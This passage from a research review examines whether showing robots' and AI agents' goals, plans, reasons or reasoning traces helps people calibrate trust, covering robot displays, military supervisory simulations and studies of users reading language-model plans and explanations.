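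Another explanation is that people were using "thinking" loosely, as when someone says a slow computer is "thinking". Someone who sees boxes light up while R5 stands still has a good reason to say that it is busy with something, and would be correct without attributing a mind to the robot. A single yes-or-no question cannot distinguish this loose use from a belief that R5 has thoughts.

The labels may also have contributed, because "Sleep" and "Detect Human" name things that people and animals do. An experimenter could test this by showing one group "Sleep" and another "low-power mode".

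Wortham and colleagues go further than their data when they say that a better mental model is associated with a stronger impression that the robot is thinking. Both were higher in the group with the display, but not necessarily in the same people. If the people who said the robot was thinking were mostly those who had misunderstood it, the result would suggest that the display confused them.

Wortham's article on the experiment for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, calls the finding "encouraging" because it suggests that a robot can be openly a machine and still be engaging. The finding is good news for companies that sell companion robots, but less so for people who make the moral hazard argument, in which treating a machine as a thinker is a step towards blaming it.

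### The same question with a phone app

When Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues tested ABOD3-AR, the phone version of the display, they again asked people whether the robot was thinking. Over five days, 45 people watched R5 in its pen, and about half of them used the app. This time there was almost no difference between the groups. Ten of the 20 app users who answered said R5 was thinking, as did 11 of the 21 others.

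Across all three experiments, 40 of 70 people with a display (57%) and 32 of 71 without one (45%) said that R5 was thinking. Combining the experiments this way is crude, but it gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 4 percentage points lower with the display to 28 points higher. So it is unclear whether a display makes people more likely to say that R5 is thinking, but it probably doesn't make them much less likely to say so, which is what the argument requires.

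On five-point scales, app users rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17) than people without the app did. They did not rate it as more intelligent, and if anything they rated it as more mechanical. Several people without the app called the robot "he", but no app user did.

Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues think R5 seemed livelier because the app showed its planner at work even when the robot looked stuck. People who found it livelier may have meant only that a lot was going on inside it. "Alive" and "mechanical" are opposites on some questionnaires, but these people seem to have found it easy to think of R5 as both active and mechanical.

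A display might have a different effect when the robot looks human. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024), which Bryson co-authored, describes a pilot study with the robot Pepper. The preliminary finding is that people may attribute more agency to Pepper when it displays its goals. Bryson's argument predicts the opposite, though a pilot study is weak evidence.

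A different kind of transparency can make people see a robot as less humanlike. van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, told children aged eight and nine that a robot lacked capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness. The children then saw it as less similar to themselves and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. They were told what the robot lacked, whereas R5's screen shows six things the robot does and leaves viewers to infer that it feels nothing. A designer who mainly wants to discourage anthropomorphism might do better with a plain statement than with a live display of the robot's plan. But lower trust is not necessarily better, and adults may react differently from children.

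### More trust in R5

The 2017 experiments did not measure trust or reliance. The researchers asked whether people would want the robot in their home, but treated this as a question about emotion. In the phone experiment, researchers asked, "Would you trust a robot like this in your home?" Twenty people in each group answered, and 17 of the app users and 11 of the others said yes. The paper reports p = 0.038, but Fisher's exact test again gives about 0.08.

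The experiment does not establish whether R5 deserved the extra trust. Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues suspect that the app eased worries about privacy by letting users see that R5 had no recording equipment. Some people without the app thought that R5 was taking pictures. If that was why they distrusted it, correcting the mistake would have made their trust better founded as well as higher. But a list of drives does not show that a robot has no camera, and one app user also wrote that R5 was "occasionally taking pictures". App users may have trusted R5 more simply because it seemed friendlier. No participant had to depend on R5, so the experiment could not show whether they would have relied on it when it was wrong.

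### A talking robot and a bee costume

R5's spoken reports helped people understand the robot about as much as the screen did. In the first experiments by Wortham and Rogers, the reports had no significant effect on people's emotional response, though they may have made people feel slightly more positive about the robot. The screen may have had a similar effect at the science centre, where 12 of the 27 visitors who saw it said they felt happy, compared with five of the 28 who didn't see it.

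For his thesis, Wortham also recruited larger and more international samples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both the display and the speech made people's mental models significantly more accurate. For understanding, at least, this largely answers the objection that the original groups were too small.

Wortham found that people who heard the robot on video were more confident, whereas the screen had hardly changed how many people said they understood R5 in the first online experiment. The worry that people can feel more confident than their understanding justifies therefore applies more to speech than to diagrams. Listeners may take a fluent sentence as a sign that there is nothing more to work out, while viewers of a diagram full of unexplained boxes can see how much they don't know.

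Wortham's robot behaved almost exactly the same with its bee-like cover on, but people found it more intelligent and more likeable. They also seem to have watched it more closely, and their mental models of it were more accurate even without a display. The display helped less than it had with the bare robot, now that the cover also drew people's attention.

A cheap costume thus changed people's judgments of the robot's intelligence, which the display did not do in any of the three experiments with the bare R5. Companies that sell robots to the public will usually give them an appealing body, so results from a robot with exposed wires may overstate how much a goal display would help their customers.

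### Sharing control of a robot arm

People watching R5 have no influence over its goals. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot guesses what the person wants and helps. The guess adds a source of error, which a goal display can reveal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* explains that without such a display, users have to stay constantly on guard and may not notice a wrong guess until the robot has moved well off course.

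A common design blends the two sets of commands:

Movement = (1 − α) × the user's command + α × the robot's command

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose a user pushes the arm to the right, towards a cup, at 10 cm per second, while the robot wrongly predicts that she wants a bottle on the left and would move the arm there at the same speed. If α is 0.6, the arm moves at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, or 2 cm per second to the left. If she can't see the robot's guess, she may not know why the arm is moving away from the cup.

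Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared four ways of showing the guess:

- a box on a tablet screen around the object that the robot thought the user wanted
- boxes around all the possible objects, with the robot's confidence in each
- a voice that named the object whenever the guess changed
- a voice that read out every likely object with its confidence, such as 60% for a bottle and 40% for a cup

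Each of 25 participants tried all four, as well as the same assistance without feedback and plain joystick control. The two tasks were putting groceries on shelves and sorting recycling from a more cluttered table. The robot always used the same method to guess the user's goal and help, so the conditions with assistance differed only in their feedback.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the user's assigned goal and reduced the number of times the guess changed. Belsare and colleagues interpret fewer changes as fewer corrections by the user. The robot also spent less time pursuing the wrong goal, whereas it would have spent more if users had made fewer corrections because they had given up and let it choose.

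This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to showing that a goal display helps people deal with a machine's mistakes, but it does not show how. Users may have spotted the robot's wrong guesses sooner, or they may have learned to move the joystick in ways the robot could interpret more easily, so that it guessed wrong less often. Either explanation could hold whether or not users thought the robot had a mind.

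Naming one object improved coordination about as much as listing all the possibilities with percentages, and speech and pictures did not differ significantly. This agrees with what Wortham and Rogers found for people who were only watching.

Participants still had clear preferences. For the shelves, 13 of the 25 liked the detailed picture best, but on the cluttered table 12 preferred the single box and only four the detailed version. Nobody liked the detailed voice best for shelving, and only two people did for sorting. One participant called it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Unlike a picture, which users can look at when they choose, a voice keeps talking while they are trying to steer.

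### Warranted trust or just more trust

Belsare and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale. They compared each of four kinds of feedback with no feedback in two tasks, which gave eight comparisons. Trust rose significantly in only one, from 4.56 to 5.52 for the single box in the sorting task. After the study, participants said that pictures had increased their trust more than speech had.

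These ratings measure how much people trusted the robot, not whether it deserved their trust. A modest increase may have been justified, since the robot pursued the right goal more of the time when it gave feedback. But this was true of all four kinds of feedback in both tasks, and trust clearly rose in only one of those eight cases. Either trust did not follow the improvement closely or, just as likely, 25 people were too few to detect smaller changes. The participants also came from a university campus, and their average age was 28. Someone with a motor impairment who depends on such an arm every day might trust it quite differently.

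To measure calibration, the researchers would have had to vary the robot's reliability, for example by making it guess wrongly in some trials. They could then have checked whether the display made people resist the arm mainly when its guess was wrong. An average trust rating over a whole task cannot show this.

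## Experiments with operators who supervise an agent

Military researchers have used simulators to study how one soldier can supervise several robots while watching for attackers, with help from agents that are sometimes wrong. In several of these experiments, an agent recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it, so the researchers can measure over-reliance directly.

### The three levels of the SAT model

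Many of these experiments use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed in 2014. It borrows from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives what is around them, then understands it, then predicts what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what they are trying to do and judges how likely they are to attack.

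The SAT model's three levels apply the same steps to an agent. The first level covers what the agent is trying to do, the second covers why, and the third covers what it expects to happen and how sure it is. In the table, each message would appear together with the ones above it.

| Level | Message to the person supervising a convoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Change to convoy path recommended. |
| 2 | Activity in area: dense fog. |
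| 3 | The new route should add 12 minutes. Chance of arriving on time: 70%. |

The first two messages follow the wording of a real experiment, and the third is invented.

In Endsley's theory, people must perceive and understand events before they can predict them. However, a display does not have to cover all three levels. Bhaskara notes that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

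Level 2 lets operators check the constraints behind an agent's plan. Suppose an agent plans a route around three constraints, and the operator has an intelligence report that makes one of them irrelevant. Level 1 alone would show her only the route. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a similar case and points out that the operator may not realise the plan is poor unless the agent shows which constraints it used.

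### An agent that is wrong one time in three

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether showing an agent's reasons reduces over-reliance. Their 60 participants were students and local people in Florida, with an average age of 21. After about an hour and a half of training, each guided a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle through a simulated city.

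Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour 18 times. Twelve recommendations were right and six were wrong, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have made 12 correct decisions. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and messages from a commander either confirmed the dangers or reported that they had cleared. Participants also had to spot threats on camera feeds and answer questions about their surroundings, and a new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

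Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog. The last group saw the reason and how long ago the agent had received that information. The percentages and discrimination scores below are calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment 1 | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
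|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Over-reliance | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Under-reliance | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Discrimination | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust score (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Showing the reason cut over-reliance by about two-thirds (p = 0.001) and barely changed how often people rejected good advice. These participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, unlike Carla in the earlier example. Correct decisions overall rose from 14.1 to 15.7, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

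People varied widely around these averages. Of the 20 who saw only the recommendation, six accepted all six wrong recommendations and only two accepted none. Among those who also saw the reason, nine accepted none and nobody accepted all six.

The reasons added no information, because the map and the commander's messages already contained everything participants needed. But the participants were busy, and seeing "dense fog" next to a recommendation may have reminded them that the commander had just reported the fog clearing.

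Decisions took about seven and a half seconds with or without the reason, and neither a workload questionnaire nor measurements of eye movements and pupil size showed a clear increase in effort. On the camera task, people who saw the reason found as many threats as those who didn't, and raised fewer false alarms.

All three groups could see what the agent was proposing. Wright and colleagues varied the reasons it gave, which belong to level 2, so their experiment does not show the effect of making only a goal or plan visible. If anything, the first group's results are a reason not to rely on level 1 alone, because participants knew which detour RoboLeader was recommending and still accepted more than half of the bad recommendations.

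The group that relied on the agent most appropriately had the lowest average trust in it, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group that also saw the age of the information. It also rated the system least usable. Choosing between these displays by trust or usability ratings would therefore have meant rejecting the one that led to the most appropriate reliance.

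### Why one extra number may have undone the gain

Adding the age of the information brought over-reliance back up to 44%, which undid about 70% of the improvement. Wright and colleagues had predicted something like this, because they expected too much detail to overwhelm people. But the addition was only a single number, and the group that saw it reported, if anything, less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only the reason. Overload could still explain the result if people coped by no longer checking the agent, and the researchers think some may have done so.

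Ambiguity seems a better explanation. Participants knew that the number showed when the agent had received its information, but nobody told them how to use it. An hour-old fog report might still be accurate, or it might be useless. An operator who can't tell may leave the decision to the agent, assuming it has already accounted for the report's age. Wright and colleagues favour this explanation, and they list the missing instructions as a limitation of their work.

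The number may also have made RoboLeader look more thorough than it was, which would fit the high trust score in that group. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some people the number alone and others a usable instruction, such as "this report is four hours old, so check it with the commander". If ambiguity was the problem, the instruction should reduce over-reliance again.

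It is uncertain how much adding the age increased wrong acceptances, because each group had only 20 people and their results varied a lot. The 95% confidence interval for wrong acceptances is about 0.5 to 1.7 with the reason alone, and about 1.6 to 3.7 with the age added.

### More information about the routes

In the first experiment, participants knew about dangers on the planned route but nothing about the detour, except that it was supposed to be at least as safe. In the second, another 60 people saw icons for both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons were therefore longer. A typical message listed a possible roadside bomb, a possible sniper and dense fog, and marked each as having high, medium or low weight in the agent's recommendation.

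| Experiment 2 | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Over-reliance | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Under-reliance | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Discrimination | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
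| Trust score (12–84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of the differences between these groups was significant. One explanation is that there was little over-reliance to remove, since people who saw no reasons accepted only one in six wrong recommendations.

However, they were only slightly better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. They rejected more than four times as many good recommendations as the same group in Experiment 1. In signal detection terms, calculated from the group averages, sensitivity (d′) rose only from 1.4 to 1.5, while bias (c) shifted from −0.8, a strong tendency to accept, to 0.2, a slight tendency to reject.

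Wright and colleagues attribute this to how they presented the choice. Participants saw one piece of information about their original route and two about the detour, which gave them more reasons to reject the detour. The researchers therefore warn that the low number of wrong acceptances means little on its own, and that the two experiments cannot be fairly compared.

Among people who saw no reasons, the extra information about the routes cut over-reliance from 54% to 17% but also slightly reduced correct decisions, from 14.1 to 13.2. Twice as many recommendations were right as wrong, so becoming suspicious of all of them led to more wrong decisions overall. Counting only how often people accepted wrong recommendations would have missed this.

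The longer messages may also have been harder to use. Decisions took 11 to 13 seconds on average, compared with about eight in the first experiment. Participants who did worse on a working memory test accepted more wrong recommendations. People who also saw the age of each report spotted fewer threats on the cameras, about 40 compared with 45 and 48 in the other two groups, so the extra detail may have distracted them from that task.

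Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their general attitude to automation. People whose answers suggested a tendency towards complacency were as good as the others at rejecting bad advice when the agent gave no reasons, but worse when it gave reasons. A group average can therefore hide the fact that a display helps careful users but harms those who most need help.

### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

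Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that showing an agent's reasons helped in a different task. College students directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered two plans and recommended one. The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

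According to Bhaskara, students who saw the agent's reasons accepted its correct recommendations 87% of the time, 11% more than those who saw only its plans. Adding uncertainty to the display raised this to 89%, which was too small to count as a difference. These figures concern good advice, so they show a fall in under-reliance. For bad advice, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that calibration, which it defines as following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, was best with the fullest display. The students took no longer to decide and did not report a heavier workload.

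Unlike in the convoy experiment, trust rose as reliance improved, though Bhaskara says it rose only once the display included uncertainty. An agent that warns people about uncertainty gives them a reason to doubt the plan, but it also gives them grounds to believe the agent when it shows no warning.

The uncertainty message and the age of RoboLeader's information are both signs that the agent could be mistaken, but showing the message seems to have helped, while showing the age seems to have done harm. A plausible reason is that an operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows which part of the plan to doubt, while one who reads "1 hour" still has to work out whether to doubt anything.

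Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface. Everyone saw the agent's reasons, and some also saw its predictions, or both its predictions and its uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but people took longer to decide. Bhaskara adds that showing uncertainty made people rate the system as less usable, and that the published results omit the statistics needed to tell whether the improvement in performance was more than chance.

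Extra information can make a task take more effort. Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed people the accuracy of the sensors behind an automated target classifier and the uncertainty of its output. Trust and correct classifications both increased, but people made decisions more slowly and had a higher workload.

### Watching a robotic mule

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot, and its screen shows them what it is doing. Participants in the experiments watched the robot and answered questions about it, but did not accept or reject anything. Their role was therefore closer to that of a person watching R5 than to that of someone approving a convoy's route.

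Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw a robot's location and the state of its resources, such as its battery. The second also saw zones that could help or harm the robot, such as areas of difficult terrain or possible shelling. The third saw all of this, plus how certain those zones were and what resources the robot was predicted to have left at the end.

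The students completed one trust questionnaire before and after watching. Average trust rose from 57 to 61 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. The overall pattern just reached significance (p = 0.045), but no individual comparison between groups did. The groups had also started at different levels, from 55 in the first to 61 in the third. A second questionnaire, about trust in robots, did not show this pattern.

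The three groups averaged 76% to 78% on the questions that all of them could fairly answer, and their workload did not differ significantly. Boyce and colleagues conclude that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and awareness, but these results only weakly support that conclusion.

A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) produced clearer results. Each participant used four versions of the display while watching a virtual environment for threats. All four showed the robot's current goal. The second added the robot's main reason for acting, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

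In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better when they saw its predictions as well as its reasons. They also trusted the robot most when they saw both. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same throughout. These results support displaying more than the agent's goal, at least to improve understanding. They do not show whether the extra trust was deserved, because participants never had to decide whether to follow the robot when it was wrong.

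### Better calibration or only more trust

The table separates the studies that measured how people used an agent's advice from those that measured only how they felt about it.

| Study | Use of the agent's advice | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Much less over-reliance with reasons, but most of the gain lost when the age of the information was added | Lowest in the group that relied on the agent best | No clear change |
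| Wright and colleagues, Experiment 2 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mercado and colleagues | Better with reasons | Higher | No clear change |
| Stowers and colleagues | Best with uncertainty, but significance unclear | Higher | No clear change |
| Boyce and colleagues | Not measured | Rose in one group, on one questionnaire | No clear change |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Not measured | Highest with reasons and predictions | No clear change |

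Showing the agent's reasons improved trust calibration in both the first convoy experiment and Mercado's study. But average trust was lower in one and higher in the other, so average trust alone does not show whether calibration improved. The two Squad Member studies found more trust, though only weakly in one, and cannot show whether the increase was an improvement.

### What reviewers make of the evidence

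Bhaskara's review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group covers five studies, including the multi-vehicle and convoy experiments. She finds that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, that further information sometimes made it worse, and that the results for trust and usability conflict. She thinks the evidence does not yet settle how much information to show, or what kind.

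The results are hard to interpret partly because the studies define greater transparency differently. After the agent's reasons, the next level added a forecast in some experiments, a statement of uncertainty in another, and the age of a report in the convoy experiments. These additions probably have different effects, so a designer cannot learn much from the finding that "high transparency" helped or harmed. The content of the message probably matters more than the amount of information.

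A wider systematic review of 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical fields reports more favourable results. It finds an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. This conclusion does not extend to the experiments in which people only monitored the agent. That is a significant gap, because someone with a robot at home will mostly be watching it, if they pay it any attention at all. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into the main screen.

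Much of the research on the SAT model comes from the laboratory that developed it, and Jessie Chen is an author of both the convoy and the 2015 Squad Member reports. The results may still be right, and the convoy report discloses findings that went against its predictions. But a replication by researchers with no stake in the model would be more useful than another study from the same group.

### From a simulator to the public

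Although these experiments had a military setting, most participants were young people taking part for money or course credit, and their ordinary backgrounds make the results somewhat easier to apply to the public. Trained soldiers might do better because they would know more about fog and roadside bombs, or worse because they might be more used to following a system's advice.

In the convoy experiments, however, people had to score 90% on a test of the display and know every icon without help before they could begin. Three people who failed were left out of the results, as were five who fell asleep. Someone who buys a household robot will probably get no such training, and a display for the public has to work for bored and inattentive people too.

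The simulator also gave participants as long as they needed to decide, because it paused once they had acknowledged a recommendation. A delivery robot approaching a junction will not usually wait for its supervisor, so a reason that takes several seconds to read may not be understood in time.

RoboLeader communicated through a text window and had no face or voice, so its reasons probably did not reduce over-reliance by stopping people from seeing it as a person. Nobody measured this, but a simpler explanation is that the reasons gave people something to compare with what they already knew. Such reasons would also be useful to members of the public, but only to those who have some independent knowledge to compare them with. A patient told that her care robot has changed her medicine "because of a new test result" may have no way to check the reason, and it might simply reassure her.

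The biggest difference is probably how often the agent failed. Participants saw six bad recommendations in an hour and a half of missions. An agent that made 18 recommendations a day and got one in a hundred wrong would give its user a bad one about every five or six days, so the user would have far less reason to keep checking. Wright and colleagues note that consistently reliable systems encourage over-trust, so people might stop reading the agent's reasons long before they needed them.

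Rare failures also change the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance. In the first convoy experiment, showing the reason lowered over-reliance by 35 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about two. When a third of the advice is bad, the display therefore prevents far more errors than it causes. If both changes stayed the same, it would cause more errors than it prevented once the agent was right more than about 94% of the time. This threshold is very rough, because the two-point rise could easily be due to chance. Even above the threshold, the display could be worth having, because accepting a route into an ambush is much worse than turning down a good detour.

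## Experiments with people who see a language model's plan or reasoning

RoboLeader's reasons were a few words long, and the people supervising it could check them against their own information. A language model can write a plan or a page of reasoning on almost any subject, often for users who are asking because they don't know the answer. Reading the plan or reasoning might help them catch a mistake, or it might only persuade them that the model is right.

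### Plans that look sound

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to do six everyday jobs with an agent built on GPT-3.5. For each job, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Within each half, some could step in while the agent worked, by giving it feedback or choosing an action themselves. This 2 × 2 design produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone saw the plan and said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome.

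He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted any other plan. Calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in all four groups. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks where the agent's original plan was sound, and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three where the plan was flawed. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 0.50.

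The two groups that could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the sound ones and about 87% of the flawed ones, so they were no more likely to trust a sound plan than a flawed one. This comparison doesn't work for the two groups that could edit the plans, because their edits changed which plans were sound. On average, their calibrated trust was no better than the other groups'.

The table shows the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor step in.

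| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Agent's result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The quality of a plan did not always match the result. The credit card plan fell short of the top score but usually worked, so much of the trust in it was reasonable. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent then nearly always chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Even when the tasks are sorted by result instead of by plan, trust averaged 87% for both the three that usually succeeded and the three that usually failed.

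The currency plan failed because it put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would look complete to most readers because it correctly listed what the user wanted. The error was in how the software turned the list into actions.

Seeing the agent carry out the plan helped a little. In the same group, trust in the currency task fell from 89% for the plan to 52% for its execution, which was still high given that the result was wrong every time.

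When people could edit the plans, their edits slightly improved the currency plan but made the sound plans worse. Among people who could not edit the plan, stepping in during the Japan task raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, accuracy was between 47% and 56% in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

The experiment varied how much people could intervene, but every group saw the plan, so it cannot show whether seeing the plan raised or lowered their trust. However, the results show that a visible plan is not enough to calibrate trust, even when people can edit it.

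He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure misled people. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites related evidence that the plans people prefer are not reliably the ones that help them. Including a group that saw a badly written plan, or no plan, would test this explanation better.

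### Reasoning beside a recommendation

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, varied what people could see. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and chose candidates with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earning money for each correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered most to the right answer, and they knew that the AI did not have it. The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without this rating and less accurate than people with it.

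Participants made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw a message that the AI was thinking but no reasoning. Another saw brief reasoning with one line of argument, and a third saw extensive reasoning with three. The words appeared on the screen one by one, as they do in many chatbots.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
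| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone became more accurate once they had the personality rating, but people who saw reasoning improved less. They also agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often in the second half, when they had good reason to overrule it. Three lines of argument had about the same effect as one.

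The effect is reliable but small, since four points is less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. Chen and colleagues report that seeing reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. Because these people started higher, their smaller gain in accuracy doesn't mean they did worse by the same amount in the second half.

These figures measure reliance, although the paper's title refers to trust. They combine agreement with right and wrong advice, so discrimination can't be calculated from them.

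In the first convoy experiment, by contrast, a short reason sharply reduced over-reliance, and that reason could directly contradict what the commander had just reported. A low personality rating does not contradict an argument about education and experience, so the participant has to weigh the rating against the argument. A page of sensible points about the other two ratings may make the low rating seem less important.

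### Which explanations expose wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that most of their participants could not solve, because people who can solve a problem themselves have little need of an explanation. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

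Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw something different:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, similar to what many products show
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it

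| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

The published rates don't support the abstract's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who saw the full trace could do this equally well. The trace led people to accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, while the two-sided explanation reduced over-reliance the most. A designer who worries most about people accepting wrong answers would still have reason to choose the two-sided explanation.

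It is also uncertain whether any of the explanations helped. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. The improvement from 0.06 to 0.21 is a difference of 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.34, which includes zero. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each person having made several judgments. Even the best groups judged only 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

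Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from a model that had no part in producing the answers. Users' sense of understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

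When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. A muddled trace may therefore be a useful sign that the model is struggling. A tidy summary could remove that sign. This would fit the finding that people shown summaries were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the groups were too small to tell.

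### Gaps and a confident tone

A reader can also check whether the reasoning itself is sound. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and then its verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

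Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. In the table, discrimination is the share of people who reported an error in the flawed reasoning minus the share who reported one in the intact reasoning.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Discrimination | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
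| Intact | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.24 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.54 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 0.51 | 2.22 |

People were fairly good at noticing contradictions and invented information when asked to look for them, and their trust fell accordingly. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in the ordinary output of six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined.

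Omissions are a particular problem in written plans because they give the user nothing false to spot. For example, a coding agent's checklist might never mention running the tests.

People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read intact reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge their results don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive.

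Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some versions and "definitely" in others. People reported an error in 50% of the hedged versions, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. These rates average 46%, but people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning, so the rates seem to include reasoning without errors. A confident tone may therefore have reduced both false alarms and the number of real errors people caught. Park and colleagues report that it had the most effect on missing steps, where a reader has the least evidence of a problem.

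No participant saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment shows which flaws people notice but not whether they would have been better off with the verdict alone.

### Feedback on outcomes

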